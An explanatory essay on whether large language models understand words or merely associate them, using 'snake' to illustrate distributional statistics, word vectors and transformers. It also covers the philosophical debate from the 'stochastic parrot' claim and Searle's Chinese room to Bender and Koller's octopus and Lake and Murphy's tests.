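# Do Large Language Models Understand Words or Only Associate Them? The Example of "Snake"

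## What is in dispute, and how a model learns what goes with "snake"

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers set its internal numbers by training it on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model understands the words it produces or only associates them. In this debate, an association is a statistical link between words that occur together, or in similar contexts, more often than they would by chance.

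Any current model can write a sentence like this invented one: "The green snake hissed and drew back its head, and the hiker knew what the venom would do." One reader takes it as a sign that the model understands "snake", while another thinks the model has only placed the word among words that usually appear near it. Both grant that the model links "snake" with the right words, such as "green", "hiss" and "venom", in the right order. They disagree about whether such links, in any number, amount to understanding.

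Fluency does not settle whether a model understands words. After a Google engineer credited the company's LaMDA model with a sense of self, The Conversation's *Google's powerful AI spotlights a human cognitive glitch* argued that fluent text gives the impression of a mind because people are used to such language coming from someone who thinks and feels. This explains why a reader might see understanding where there is none, but it does not show that models lack understanding.

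### Four things that "understand" may mean

Part of the difficulty is the verb "understand." A person who understands the word "snake" can usually do four different things, and people ordinarily use one word for all four because they tend to occur together in humans.

Correct use is the least demanding. It means using "snake" where other competent speakers would, and not writing that a snake folded its wings. Inference requires more, such as concluding from "there is a snake in the shed" that there is a reptile in the shed and that the animal has no legs. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing in the world it stands for. When someone says "snake", the word is about snakes, not about eels or nothing. Acquaintance is knowing what a snake looks like when it moves through grass, or what its hiss sounds like.

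An animal or person can have some of these abilities without the others. A dog that a snake has bitten may be well acquainted with snakes but has no word for them. Someone who has only read about snakes can draw most of the inferences and surely refers to snakes, but has no acquaintance with them. A parrot might squawk "snake" at the sight of one and infer nothing. So when people disagree about whether a model understands "snake", they may have different abilities in mind. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine, in *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, that asking for a yes or no on whether a model has meaning misdirects the conversation. Pavlick would rather have a precise account of the behaviour that needs explaining, and then test it.

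### Counting the company a word keeps

Before a model processes a sentence, software cuts it into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model takes as input and predicts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so that "highest" may become "high" and "est". "Snake" would normally be one token and "snakelike" perhaps two. The model receives each token as its number in a fixed list, and the number itself does not indicate what the token means.

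Training then consists mainly of next-token prediction. Given "The snake began to", the model assigns a probability to every token in the list. Suppose that "hiss" gets 0.3 and that the text does continue with "hiss". The model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability, here −log2 0.3, or 1.74 bits. The training algorithm adjusts the internal numbers a little, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller; at a probability of 0.6 it would have been 0.74 bits. (The probabilities are made up, the arithmetic is not.) For a whole sentence the probabilities multiply:

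P(the snake hissed) = P(the) × P(snake | the) × P(hissed | the snake)

Early language models estimated these probabilities by counting. To get the probability of "hissed" after "snake", they divided the number of times "snake hissed" occurred by the number of times "snake" occurred. This method fails for longer contexts because most long sequences of words occur once or never. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares the training task of modern models to the cloze test, a school exercise from 1953 in which pupils fill in a missing word. He also points out that most models have room to memorise only a small fraction of their training text. They need some way to guess the rest.

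Guessing is possible because words occur in regular patterns. The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist J. R. Firth gave it its best-known form in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of "coffee" and "tea", which both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so a program can group them without a definition of either. A known weakness of the hypothesis is that opposites also appear in similar contexts. "Hot" and "cold" fit into the same sentences, as do "venomous" and "harmless" in a guide to snakes, so a method based only on contexts tends to place them close together.

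A toy example shows how counting turns into something like knowledge of what goes with what. Imagine a program that moves through a small text and, for each word, notes every word that stands near it. It ends up with 1,000 pairs of a word and a context word. "Snake" is the word in 20 of these pairs. The context word is "hiss" in 10 pairs, "green" in 50 and "the" in 200. A standard measure of association, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words meet with how often they would meet by chance:

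PMI(w, c) = log2 [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ]

For "snake" and "hiss", which meet 5 times, this is log2 [0.005 / (0.02 × 0.01)], or log2 25, which is 4.64.

| Context word | Pairs with this context | Meetings with "snake" expected by chance | Meetings counted | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hiss | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 4.64 |
| green | 50 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| the | 200 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

"Green" and "the" each occur next to "snake" 4 times, but the measure separates them. "The" is so common that chance alone predicts all 4 occurrences, whereas "green" occurs next to "snake" four times as often as expected by chance. The measure is unreliable when counts are small. A context word that occurs only once in the text, and happens to be next to "snake", scores log2 50, or 5.64, and so outranks "hiss". This is one reason models need so much text.

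The row of scores for "snake", here (4.64, 2, 0), is a simple word vector, a list of numbers by which a model represents a word. Words used in similar ways have vectors that lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "kettle" has the scores (4, 0, 0), because kettles also hiss, its cosine with "snake" is 0.92, so the two words appear very similar. Adding one more context, "boil", with a score of 5 for "kettle" and 0 for "snake", lowers the cosine to 0.57. With thousands of contexts, the vector for "kettle" lies near those for other kitchen equipment.

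Each number in such a row indicates that two words go together, but not how they are related. The 4.64 would be the same whether the text had snakes hissing or people hissing at snakes, and the whole row would stay the same if someone replaced "snake" with another label throughout.

Since about 2013, programs have mostly learned word vectors instead of building them from counts. Word2vec, the method that made this popular, starts with random vectors of a few hundred numbers. One version uses each word to predict its neighbours, moving the vectors of words that occur together closer and those of randomly chosen pairs further apart. The result is more compact than a table of counts and works better for rare words, but both are based on which words occur near each other.

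### What a transformer adds

Both the table and word2vec give each word exactly one vector, so "snake" has the same vector whether it means a reptile ("the snake hissed"), a treacherous colleague ("that snake in accounting") or clearing a pipe ("snake the drain"). That vector blends the three meanings, and the reptile dominates because people write about it more.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, starts with a fixed vector for each token and revises it in every layer. A mechanism called attention computes, for each token, a set of weights over the other tokens it has access to, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the token's own vector. The vector for "snake" therefore picks up information from "hissed" in one sentence and from "accounting" in another, and after a few dozen layers the two versions of the vector can be quite far apart.

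BERT, a Google model from 2018, processes a sentence in both directions at once, so its vector for "snake" differs in all three phrases. GPT-type models process text from left to right. When such a model reaches "snake" at the start of "snake the drain", it has not yet processed "drain", so the plumbing sense can only show up in the vectors of later words. If "The plumber had to" comes first, the vector for "snake" itself can reflect that sense. Both kinds of model represent a word in the context of its sentence, which a table of pairs cannot do, so word order and who did what to whom can affect the prediction.

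For this reason, a popular picture of how language models work is misleading. *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?*, a post by an engineer on the discussion forum The Motte, says that subtracting the vector for "legs" from the vector for "reptile" gives approximately "snake". A reply objected that this is not an adequate basis for explaining how language models behave, which seems right. The arithmetic comes from older models that gave each word a single vector. Even in those models, subtracting the vector for "legs" is not the same as taking away limbs, because the vector reflects all the contexts in which the word appears, including those about chairs, trousers and spiders. "Snake" and "legs" may well appear together more often than chance predicts, since people like to remark that snakes have no legs. The post also treats next-word prediction as the job of a second program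 wrapped around the language model, when in fact the model learns its vectors by predicting the next word.

Vector arithmetic does happen inside language models. Pavlick told Quanta Magazine about a small vector in one model that produces "Paris" when added to a question about France and "Warsaw" when added to one about Poland. But such a vector is only one part of a large computation. Researchers had to experiment on the network's internal activity to find it, because a list of words would not have revealed it.

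Leading models now also train on images and sound. A current model may have processed a great many photographs of snakes and some recordings of hissing, which bears directly on acquaintance. Van Duijn and colleagues add that models which act, for instance by deleting a file and then failing to open it, get a kind of feedback on their words that earlier models never had, though it mostly arrives as text. Much of the dispute still concerns models trained only on text. The leading products no longer fit that description, but text-only models remain the clean case for asking what words alone can supply.

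### The "stochastic parrot"

The best-known phrase for the sceptical view is "stochastic parrot", from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. A post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, *Phrase: stochastic parrot*, credits the linguist Emily Bender with coining the phrase. The paper describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words it has observed, according to probabilities, "but without any reference to meaning". It also states that no language understanding takes place when such models do well on tests of understanding.

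It gives two grounds for this, one experimental and one theoretical. In the experiments, the models failed once researchers removed accidental clues from the tests. That was true of BERT and its relatives, but it is weak evidence about models five years newer. The theoretical ground is that a language pairs forms with meanings and the training data contain only forms, so a model has no access to meaning. This argument depends on what one takes meaning to be, so no test score can refute it.

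The phrase's meaning has since drifted. In March 2026 Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published a post called "No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the post and disputes it. According to the essay, Mitchell applies the phrase to language models, not to the larger AI systems that companies build around them, and also uses it to name the logical error of inferring intelligence from fluent language. In the discussion of the essay, a reader quotes one of the 2021 paper's authors on another misreading, that "parrot" means repeating text word for word. The author meant that smaller pieces are recombined according to how probable they are.

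The essay replies that the original phrase was not meant as a warning about human error. The 2021 text partly supports both sides. As Mitchell says, it warns at length that people read meaning into any fluent text. But it also makes a claim about the models themselves, which is what most people mean when they repeat the phrase.

The essay separates seven claims that people make under the same label, among them that a model only looks up which token tends to follow which, that it cannot reason, that its knowledge is frozen, and that nobody can hold it accountable for what it writes. Some of these claims have held up poorly, and the essay cites models that now reason at expert level in contest and research mathematics. Success in mathematics does not settle whether a model's words connect to anything outside language. A commenter noticed that the list leaves out the claim that they don't, although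 it is the claim that matters most for a word like "snake".

The paper holds that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading of the passage, takes this to mean that the data lack the intention behind the words and hold only traces of it. Much of the web does consist of people sharing thoughts with others. For example, a hiker who posts "snake on the north trail" wants to warn someone. A model can learn the form of the warning, but on this reading it would still not be warning anybody.

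### How researchers divide

Experts were almost evenly split in 2022 on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software, in May and June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT. The results are based on 327 respondents who had recently published in the field, about 5% of those eligible. Among these respondents, 51% agreed that some such model could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. The figure was 67% for models that also receive images or other input.

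The statement concerned a possible model, so the 51% agreement is not a verdict on any system that existed at the time. The survey also deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. In the United States 61% of respondents agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Since Americans were heavily overrepresented, the field as a whole may have been somewhat more sceptical than the 51% suggests. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could measure understanding even in principle. Evidently some respondents believed that a model could learn to understand from text but that no text-based test could show that it had.

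A survey of this kind shows how many people hold each view, but not why. Søgaard sorts the reasons into five positions found in the literature and adds a sixth. The positions differ on inference, reference, and what reference would depend on.

| Position | Inferences about snakes | Reference to snakes | What the reference rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | no | no | |
| Inference only | yes | no | |
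| Reference through structure | yes | yes | a match between how the model arranges its concepts and how things are arranged |
| Reference through community | yes | yes | the model's place in a chain of people using the word |
| Reference for chatbots only | yes | only after training on human feedback | exchange with people |
| Combined view | yes | yes | structure and community together |

The philosopher John Searle held the form-only position about computer programs in general. Bender and Alexander Koller hold it about language models, and support it with a thought experiment in which an octopus learns English by tapping an undersea cable. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend inference only. Pavlick appears among those who think that structure could secure reference, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen among those who think that the community of speakers could. Patrick Butlin attributes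 reference only to chatbots, as do Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, because only chatbots have learned from people's responses. Søgaard holds the combined view.

Søgaard objects to the chatbot position by supposing that a model is already so good at dialogue that training on human feedback changes none of its numbers. The versions before and after training would then be identical, yet on that position only the later one would refer to snakes. Copies of the two versions would differ in the same way. Most people will find that hard to accept, though a philosopher who thinks that reference depends on history could accept it.

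A different problem for the community position is that it may be too permissive. Søgaard imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked "door" with slamming and the other because it has linked "door" with Benny. They have the same training text and the same connection to the people who wrote it. If only that connection matters, there is no reason to say that the first model understands "door" any better, yet it plainly seems to.

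Søgaard thinks it would be odd to deny that models grasp relations between pieces of text, since they do well on tests of synonyms, analogies and what follows from what, and lack the memory to have stored all the answers. Søgaard suspects that defenders of the form-only position would grant this if pressed, but would refuse to call it semantics. That may be right, but the two sides also disagree about what counts as meaning. Søgaard counts relations between pieces of text as one part of it. For Bender and colleagues, meaning is what a form is paired with, and more forms cannot take its place, however many there are or however well ordered. A model that always infers "reptile" from "snake" would therefore meet Søgaard's standard but not theirs.

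## The argument that meaning consists in relations

Søgaard thinks that relations between words make up at least part of meaning, a view older than computers. Its defenders hold that a word gets its meaning from its place among other words or, in later versions, from a concept's place among other concepts. If they are right, a model that has processed only text could have a good part of the meaning of "snake".

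### From Saussure to conceptual roles

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, whose lectures appeared in print in 1916, treated a language as a system in which each word gets its value from its contrast with the others. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, recount one of his examples. French speakers use "mouton" for both the animal and its meat. English speakers have "mutton" for the meat, so "sheep" has a narrower meaning than "mouton", even when speakers of the two languages use these words for the same animal. Similarly, if English had no word "worm" and gardeners called earthworms small snakes, "snake" would have a different value, even though the animals would be the same.

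Saussure also grouped words into series. "Teaching" goes with "teacher" because of its form and with "learning" because of its meaning, while "teach" goes with "peach" only because they sound alike. The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev narrowed this to words that can fill the same place in a sentence. Mickus (2024) argues in *Language Models and the Paradigmatic Axis* that language models capture this relation. Given "The hiker stepped on a", a model assigns probabilities to words such as "snake", "twig" and "rake", and the resulting list records which words can replace one another, and how readily. This does not show that the list gives the words' meanings. The American linguist Zellig Harris, who developed a method for classifying words by what can replace them, thought that distribution correlates with meaning but, as Mickus points out, kept the two strictly apart.

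Philosophers extended the idea from words to thoughts. Conceptual role semantics is the theory that a concept's meaning is the part it plays in inference and in relation to other concepts. Gilbert Harman was an early defender in the 1970s. Block (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Semantics, conceptual role*, defines the meaning of a representation as its role in the cognitive life of an agent, "for example, in perception, thought and decision-making". This role includes possible uses as well as actual ones, so the role of "snake" in a hiker's mind includes the conclusion that the animal has no legs and what the hiker would do on hearing a hiss, even if the hiker never hears one.

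This goes well beyond association, because inferences have a direction. If something is a snake, it must be a reptile, but a reptile need not be a snake. Block's list also begins with perception, but a model trained only on text has no states that a snake could cause, so at best it has the part of the role that involves thought.

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport has argued that relations among symbols can still be enough for understanding. Semantics is usually the study of how symbols relate to what they mean. Rapaport (2000), in *How to Pass a Turing Test*, proposes treating those meanings as symbols too. In a hiker's brain, one pattern of activity goes with the word "snake" and another with the remembered animal. Because both patterns are in the brain, the link between them is internal, and a computer can handle relations of that kind. People often understand one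 domain in terms of another, as a beginner might understand electric current by comparing it to water. In Rapaport's account, this process must end at a domain that the system understands only in terms of itself.

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, nevertheless finds it "not at all clear" that language models understand language, and classes both the distributional and the conceptual-role approach as syntax because both concern relations inside a system. But Rapaport also responds to the objection that language models are only "stochastic parrots", arguing that a description of what a model does at the lowest level cannot settle whether it yields meaning. At that level a brain only fires neurons, and almost everyone agrees that the firing yields meaning.

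### Piantadosi and Hill's argument

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022), the best-known application of conceptual roles to language models, argues against the assumption that a word gets its meaning from its referent, the thing it stands for. Many meaningful words, such as "justice", have no referent, or none that anyone could point to. People know what "perpetual motion machine" means even though nobody can build one. San Francisco has no king, but people can still work out that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio. Similarly, readers of old bestiaries know a good deal about the basilisk, a serpent that kills with a glance, although no such animal exists.

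Other expressions have the same referent but different meanings. The philosopher Gottlob Frege's example was "the morning star" and "the evening star", which both refer to Venus, though people once took them for two different objects. Similarly, "adder" and "common viper" are names for one species of snake, but someone who doesn't know this might think they are two. If the referent were all there is to meaning, it would be hard to say what that person is confused about.

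Piantadosi and Hill then turn to ordinary concrete words, such as "postage stamp". A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones, though most people picture a stamp as a small piece of paper. Nobody has considered all these cases in advance, so people cannot have learned the word as a list of referents. They know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. The concept depends on "payment", "letter" and "delivery", and changes with them. For example, once credit cards existed, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with one.

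Piantadosi and Hill conclude that relations among internal states carry much of meaning, in both brains and networks. On this view, one cannot tell what meanings a model lacks from its training text, architecture or training task, and has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. Text might be enough to build up the right relations because human concepts shaped it, much as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. The two also cite a 1980 result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of only one dimension. That result is about physical systems, and they offer it as an analogy for text, but it suggests that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from words.

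The argument works against anyone who thinks that meaning is nothing but reference. It is weaker for "snake" than for "stamp", because anything that does a stamp's job is a stamp, while what makes something a snake is partly a fact about the animal. A slow worm is a long, scaly, legless lizard that people often mistake for a snake. They are wrong however well the concepts "long", "scaly" and "legless" fit together in their minds. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by treating reference as one optional part of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. Reference seems relevant to "snake". Whether a model's word could inherit its reference from the people who wrote the training text is a further question.

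Their standard is how internal states relate to each other. They cite studies of word vectors, but they also rely on models' good performance on tasks such as answering factual questions and continuing stories. That performance is indirect evidence at best, since a model might reach the right answers through states that relate to each other quite differently from a person's.

### Children, chemists and angels

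In the blogger Scott Alexander's short story *Meaningful*, a sceptic's objection to an AI is also made against the sceptic. Two children read a sentence by the AI about boys splashing water on each other until they are wet. One is impressed that the AI understands water. The other objects that it has only relationships between words, and no idea what water looks like or how it feels to be wet.

Two chemists overhear them. One remarks that the children don't understand water either, because they don't know that it is hydrogen and oxygen. They only know how sensations relate to each other, such as that a clear, shiny look goes with a cold, wet feel. The other wonders whether chemists understand it any better, since quantum fields and perhaps deeper things lie beneath the chemistry. Two angels watching the chemists are impressed by how far humans get with symbols made from sense data and no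 contact with what is real. Above them all, God sits alone and admires the patterns of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules.

In the comments, Alexander wrote that language, sense data and chemistry are each consistent systems, and that the mapping from one to another can be learned. Alexander rejects the idea that one of them is the real thing and the others are mere symbol-shuffling.

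The story challenges the claim that a model has "only relations", since in some sense the child has only relations too. But it does not make the levels equal, because the child's concept of water is tied to water in a way that no sentence is. She gets wet when somebody throws a bucket of water at her, and she can find water when she is thirsty. A reader of the story proposed a test along these lines, that a computer knows what a word means if it can do something non-linguistic that goes with the word, such as picking out the right picture. Many current models can pick out a picture of a snake. A text-only model cannot, and Alexander's regress gives no reason to dismiss this limitation.

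### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

Three thought experiments are meant to show that relations among symbols could never amount to understanding. The oldest is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with books of rules. Chinese speakers outside pass in written questions. The person looks up the shapes in the books, copies out the ones that the rules prescribe, and passes back answers that make sense to the people outside. The person could answer any number of questions about snakes this way without knowing that they were about snakes, even after finding a snake in the room. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this person does, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

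The usual answer, known as the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of the room. Perhaps the whole system understands Chinese, as a brain understands English even though none of its neurons do. Searle's supporters can respond that if the person memorized all the rules, the whole system would be inside one head, and that person would still not understand Chinese.

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) give a more practical version of this reply in *The Singleton Fallacy*. They argue that if "real" understanding makes no difference to what a system does, it need not concern anyone. They imagine a robot doorman that opens the door when somebody carrying a stack of heavy boxes shouts "door!" It would be strange, they think, to deny that the robot understood. Many readers will agree, but the example supports text-only models less than it seems to, because the doorman has cameras and arms.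 The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who thinks Searle is right about programs that only exchange text, also distinguishes such programs from robots. In *Language writ large* (2025), he argues that Searle could carry out a text-only program by hand but could not in the same way become a robot, because sensing and moving are more than computation.

Searle's thought experiment therefore establishes less than he wanted, because the person's ignorance does not prove that the system is ignorant. The thought experiment does show that the room could give correct answers about snakes even if nobody inside could recognize one.

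In a 1990 thought experiment, Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone. Each definition consists of Chinese words that the learner would also have to look up. An English dictionary would be no better for someone who knew no English. It might define a snake as a legless reptile and a reptile as an animal such as a snake or a lizard, which would only lead the learner from one unknown word to another. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is a connection between words and something other than words, such as perception or action, and Harnad's premise is that definitions alone cannot supply it, however many there are.

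The premise allows people to talk about things they have never encountered. Harnad distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, through words. Someone who has seen legs, scales and lizards can learn what a snake is from a description. But indirect grounding depends on direct grounding, which ChatGPT lacks. Harnad is surprised by what ChatGPT can do without it, and suspects that regularities in language itself, which appear only at very large scale, partly compensate.

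Defenders of the relational view can point out that a whole dictionary contains far more structure than any single definition. Piantadosi and Hill cite work from 2017 in which researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without telling the program which words matched. The pattern of relations around "snake" was apparently distinctive enough to identify the matching word in another language. This is a substantive reply to the claim that definitions merely go in circles, but it connects words only to other words. Relabelling every word would leave the whole pattern unchanged, so it is fair to ask what in the pattern could connect "snake" to actual snakes. Harnad adds a requirement that no such work addresses, which is that understanding a sentence must feel like something. If he is right, evidence about relations cannot decide whether a model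 understands.

The octopus test comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*; NLU stands for natural language understanding. They begin with definitions. Form is anything one can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i. One pair might consist of "There's a snake by your tent" and the intent to make you keep away from the snake. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. According to the argument, a model that receives only the expressions has no way to learn which intents they convey.

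In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. Small talk goes well because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, so it sends a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" This may satisfy A, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks for help making a weapon from a couple of sticks. O cannot help. Bender and Koller gave the same request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

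Sahlgren and Carlsson reply that if the octopus listened to the transatlantic internet cable for twenty years instead, it might well have something sensible to suggest about sticks and bears. They have proved right, since current chatbots readily give usable advice about a bear or a snakebite. Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many answers. As a prediction about behaviour, this has not held up, and models evidently do something other than memorise answers.

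Sahlgren and Carlsson concede that a model trained only on text could not recognise a bear or a pair of sticks, though it might describe both accurately. But they deny that recognition is the whole of understanding. In their view there are several kinds of understanding, including producing coherent language, identifying things, grasping other people's intentions and doing what an instruction asks, of which the octopus has the first. They also object to using intents as the test of understanding. A simple scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables has something like intentions of its own and can sort its customers' requests into types, so by that test it would understand more than a language model that does well at reading comprehension.

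Piantadosi and Hill compare the octopus O to people who don't know that water is H2O. Such people could not pick out water by its chemical composition, but nobody would call their word "water" meaningless. They lack part of the concept, which becomes richer when they learn some chemistry. Similarly, O lacks the part about what coconuts look like. This seems a fair account of O, though somebody facing a bear would need the missing part most.

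Their charge that Bender and Koller simply assume that meaning is reference is only partly right. Bender and Koller define meaning by intent, and they allow intents about bank accounts and about hypothetical worlds in a speaker's mind, so a phrase without a referent, such as "the king of San Francisco", is no problem for them. But they do assume that intents lie outside language and leave too little trace in expressions to be learned from them.

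Two of Bender and Koller's own examples cast doubt on that assumption. In one, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. They call the test ridiculous, which is their point. Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, short checks that specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could use these, but only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. Similarly, real text about snakes includes many photo captions, field notes and accident reports, in which people record what they saw and what happened next, so the text that models train on is less purely form than the text in the thought experiment.

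The other example is machine translation. Bender and Koller acknowledge that if programs trained on separate text in two languages translated as well as programs trained on matched translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require understanding. They may be right, but if so, it is hard to see what a text-only model could do that would be evidence against their conclusion.

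### If every relation counts

The relational view has another problem. If the meaning of "snake" depends on its relations to other words, and their meanings depend on their relations to still others, then any change in meaning should spread. The encyclopedia entry *Meaning Holism* explains that the inferences people accept for a word depend on what they mean by their other words. If nobody can separate the inferences that belong to a word's meaning from those that are merely beliefs about the world, there is no obvious point at which the change would stop spreading.

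Suppose a hiker learns that snakes use their tongues to smell. This adds new inferences to "snake", "tongue" and "smell", then to "nose", and so on through the vocabulary. On a strict reading of the relational view, the hiker and a friend who has not learned this no longer mean the same thing by "snake" or any other word. They could not even disagree about whether the snake on the path is venomous, because each would be talking about something different. *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism* draws out this consequence. Fodor and Lepore made this loss of shared meaning a leading objection to such theories in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991) and later work. Rapaport (2003), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, answered that when a difference in meaning causes trouble, speakers negotiate until the trouble ends.

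Grindrod and colleagues give a different answer and built models to support it. They distinguish a change in a word vector's position from a change in its distances from other word vectors. Rotating the whole vector space changes the positions but none of the distances, so position by itself doesn't matter. If meaning lies in relations, a word's meaning changes only when its distances from other words change.

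Their first model counts neighbouring words in Gertrude Stein's *The Making of Americans*, a very repetitive novel of about 522,000 words. They then added a short story by Ernest Hemingway of just under 1,500 words and compared the similarity scores. Every score for "know" changed, as the objection predicts, but only slightly. Its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its nine nearest neighbours and their order stayed the same. "Know" occurs 1,405 times in the novel and three times in the story. "Glass" occurs twice in the novel and five times in the story, which is set in a café, and its nearest neighbours changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter".

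A larger test gave a similar result. Word2vec was trained on 143 million words of Wikipedia, and then again with 21 million words of a philosophy encyclopedia added. The ten nearest neighbours of "can" stayed the same, except that the last two swapped places. The neighbours of "atomism", which occurs nine times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia, changed noticeably. So words that people use often and consistently keep similar neighbours, while the neighbours of rarer words change when new text uses those words differently. By this reasoning, adding a handbook on reptiles to a large body of text would barely change the neighbours of "snake", but might well change those of "keeled", a word for ridged scales that otherwise appears mostly in writing about boats.

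That is a good answer to the objection that everything changes at once. How similar two people's meanings must be for them to understand each other remains open, and Grindrod and colleagues suggest that it may be a matter of degree. For example, a guest who says yes to peas and unexpectedly gets marrowfat peas means something slightly different by "peas" than the host does.

Some of the stability they measure may, however, arise because opposites tend to have similar neighbours. A village where everyone believes that snakes are venomous and one where everyone believes that they are harmless might produce very similar lists of neighbours for "snake", although the villagers would draw opposite conclusions on finding a snake. Grindrod and colleagues have shown that distribution is stable, but conceptual role semantics also needs inferential role to be stable, and lists of neighbours measure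 that rather crudely.

### What else a word has to do

The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy accept that a concept belongs to a network of other concepts. For example, if someone can't come to a reception "because of Fred", and Fred turns out to be a dog, the listener can work out why from what dogs need. But in *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), they argue that a theory of word meaning must also explain what people do with words, and they list five such uses. The snake sentences in the table are invented examples of these uses.

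| What a word's meaning must support | Example from Lake and Murphy | The same with snakes |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what one perceives | "That knife is in the wrong place." | "There's a snake on the step." |
| Choosing words to suit one's goals | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter." | "I want a stick to move this snake." |
| Responding to instructions | "Pick up the knife carefully." | "Step back from the snake." |
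| Making and understanding new combinations | "apartment dog" | "office snake" |
| Changing one's beliefs | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals." | "Slow worms are lizards, not snakes." |

In their view, the models of the time were good at judging which words are similar and poor at nearly everything else. Their tests used GPT-2 and BERT, so the results are dated, but they illustrate the criticism. To test new combinations of words, they took 15 phrases, each with a property that people attribute to the whole phrase more than to its parts. Empty stores lose money, for example, though neither stores nor empty things typically do. GPT-2 agreed with people on 7 of the 15. It assigned a higher probability to "are rusty" after "new saws" than after "ancient saws".

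They also tested what BERT and GPT-2 had learned about 31 animals by comparing the probabilities of "bird", "insect", "mammal" and "fish" after phrases such as "A squirrel is a". BERT chose correctly 54.8% of the time in the singular and 77.4% in the plural, where guessing would give 25%. It classed "whales" as mammals but "a whale" as a fish. GPT-2 did better in the singular, at 83.9%, and the same in the plural, but its singular and plural answers differed for about a third of the animals. When the choice was between legs, fins and wings, BERT chose wings for every animal in the singular, though none of the animals in that test had wings. Lake and Murphy left out reptiles, including snakes, because "reptile" is not a single token in BERT.

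The inconsistency was the serious problem, because someone who believes that whales are mammals also believes that a whale is a mammal. Whatever BERT had stored was tied to particular wordings. Current models rarely make mistakes on questions this simple. They also follow written instructions and can say something sensible about an office snake, so the last three requirements no longer separate people from models as they did in 2020, at least when the response can be given in words.

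The requirement of perception is harder to meet, and Lake and Murphy doubted that pictures alone would be enough. They tried a captioning program that had trained on some 1,600 scenes containing suitcases. It described new photographs of suitcases well, but it also mistakenly reported a suitcase on top of a blue car whose bonnet was open. An object recognition program correctly identified ordinary umbrellas, but for photographs of frogs and monkeys sheltering under leaves and flowers, it typically ranked "umbrella" 181st among its 1,000 possible labels. The programs had learned what suitcases and umbrellas look like but not what they are for. These programs are old too, but the point about concepts still holds. A model that calls every long thin shape in the grass a snake has connected the word to something outside language but still lacks the concept.

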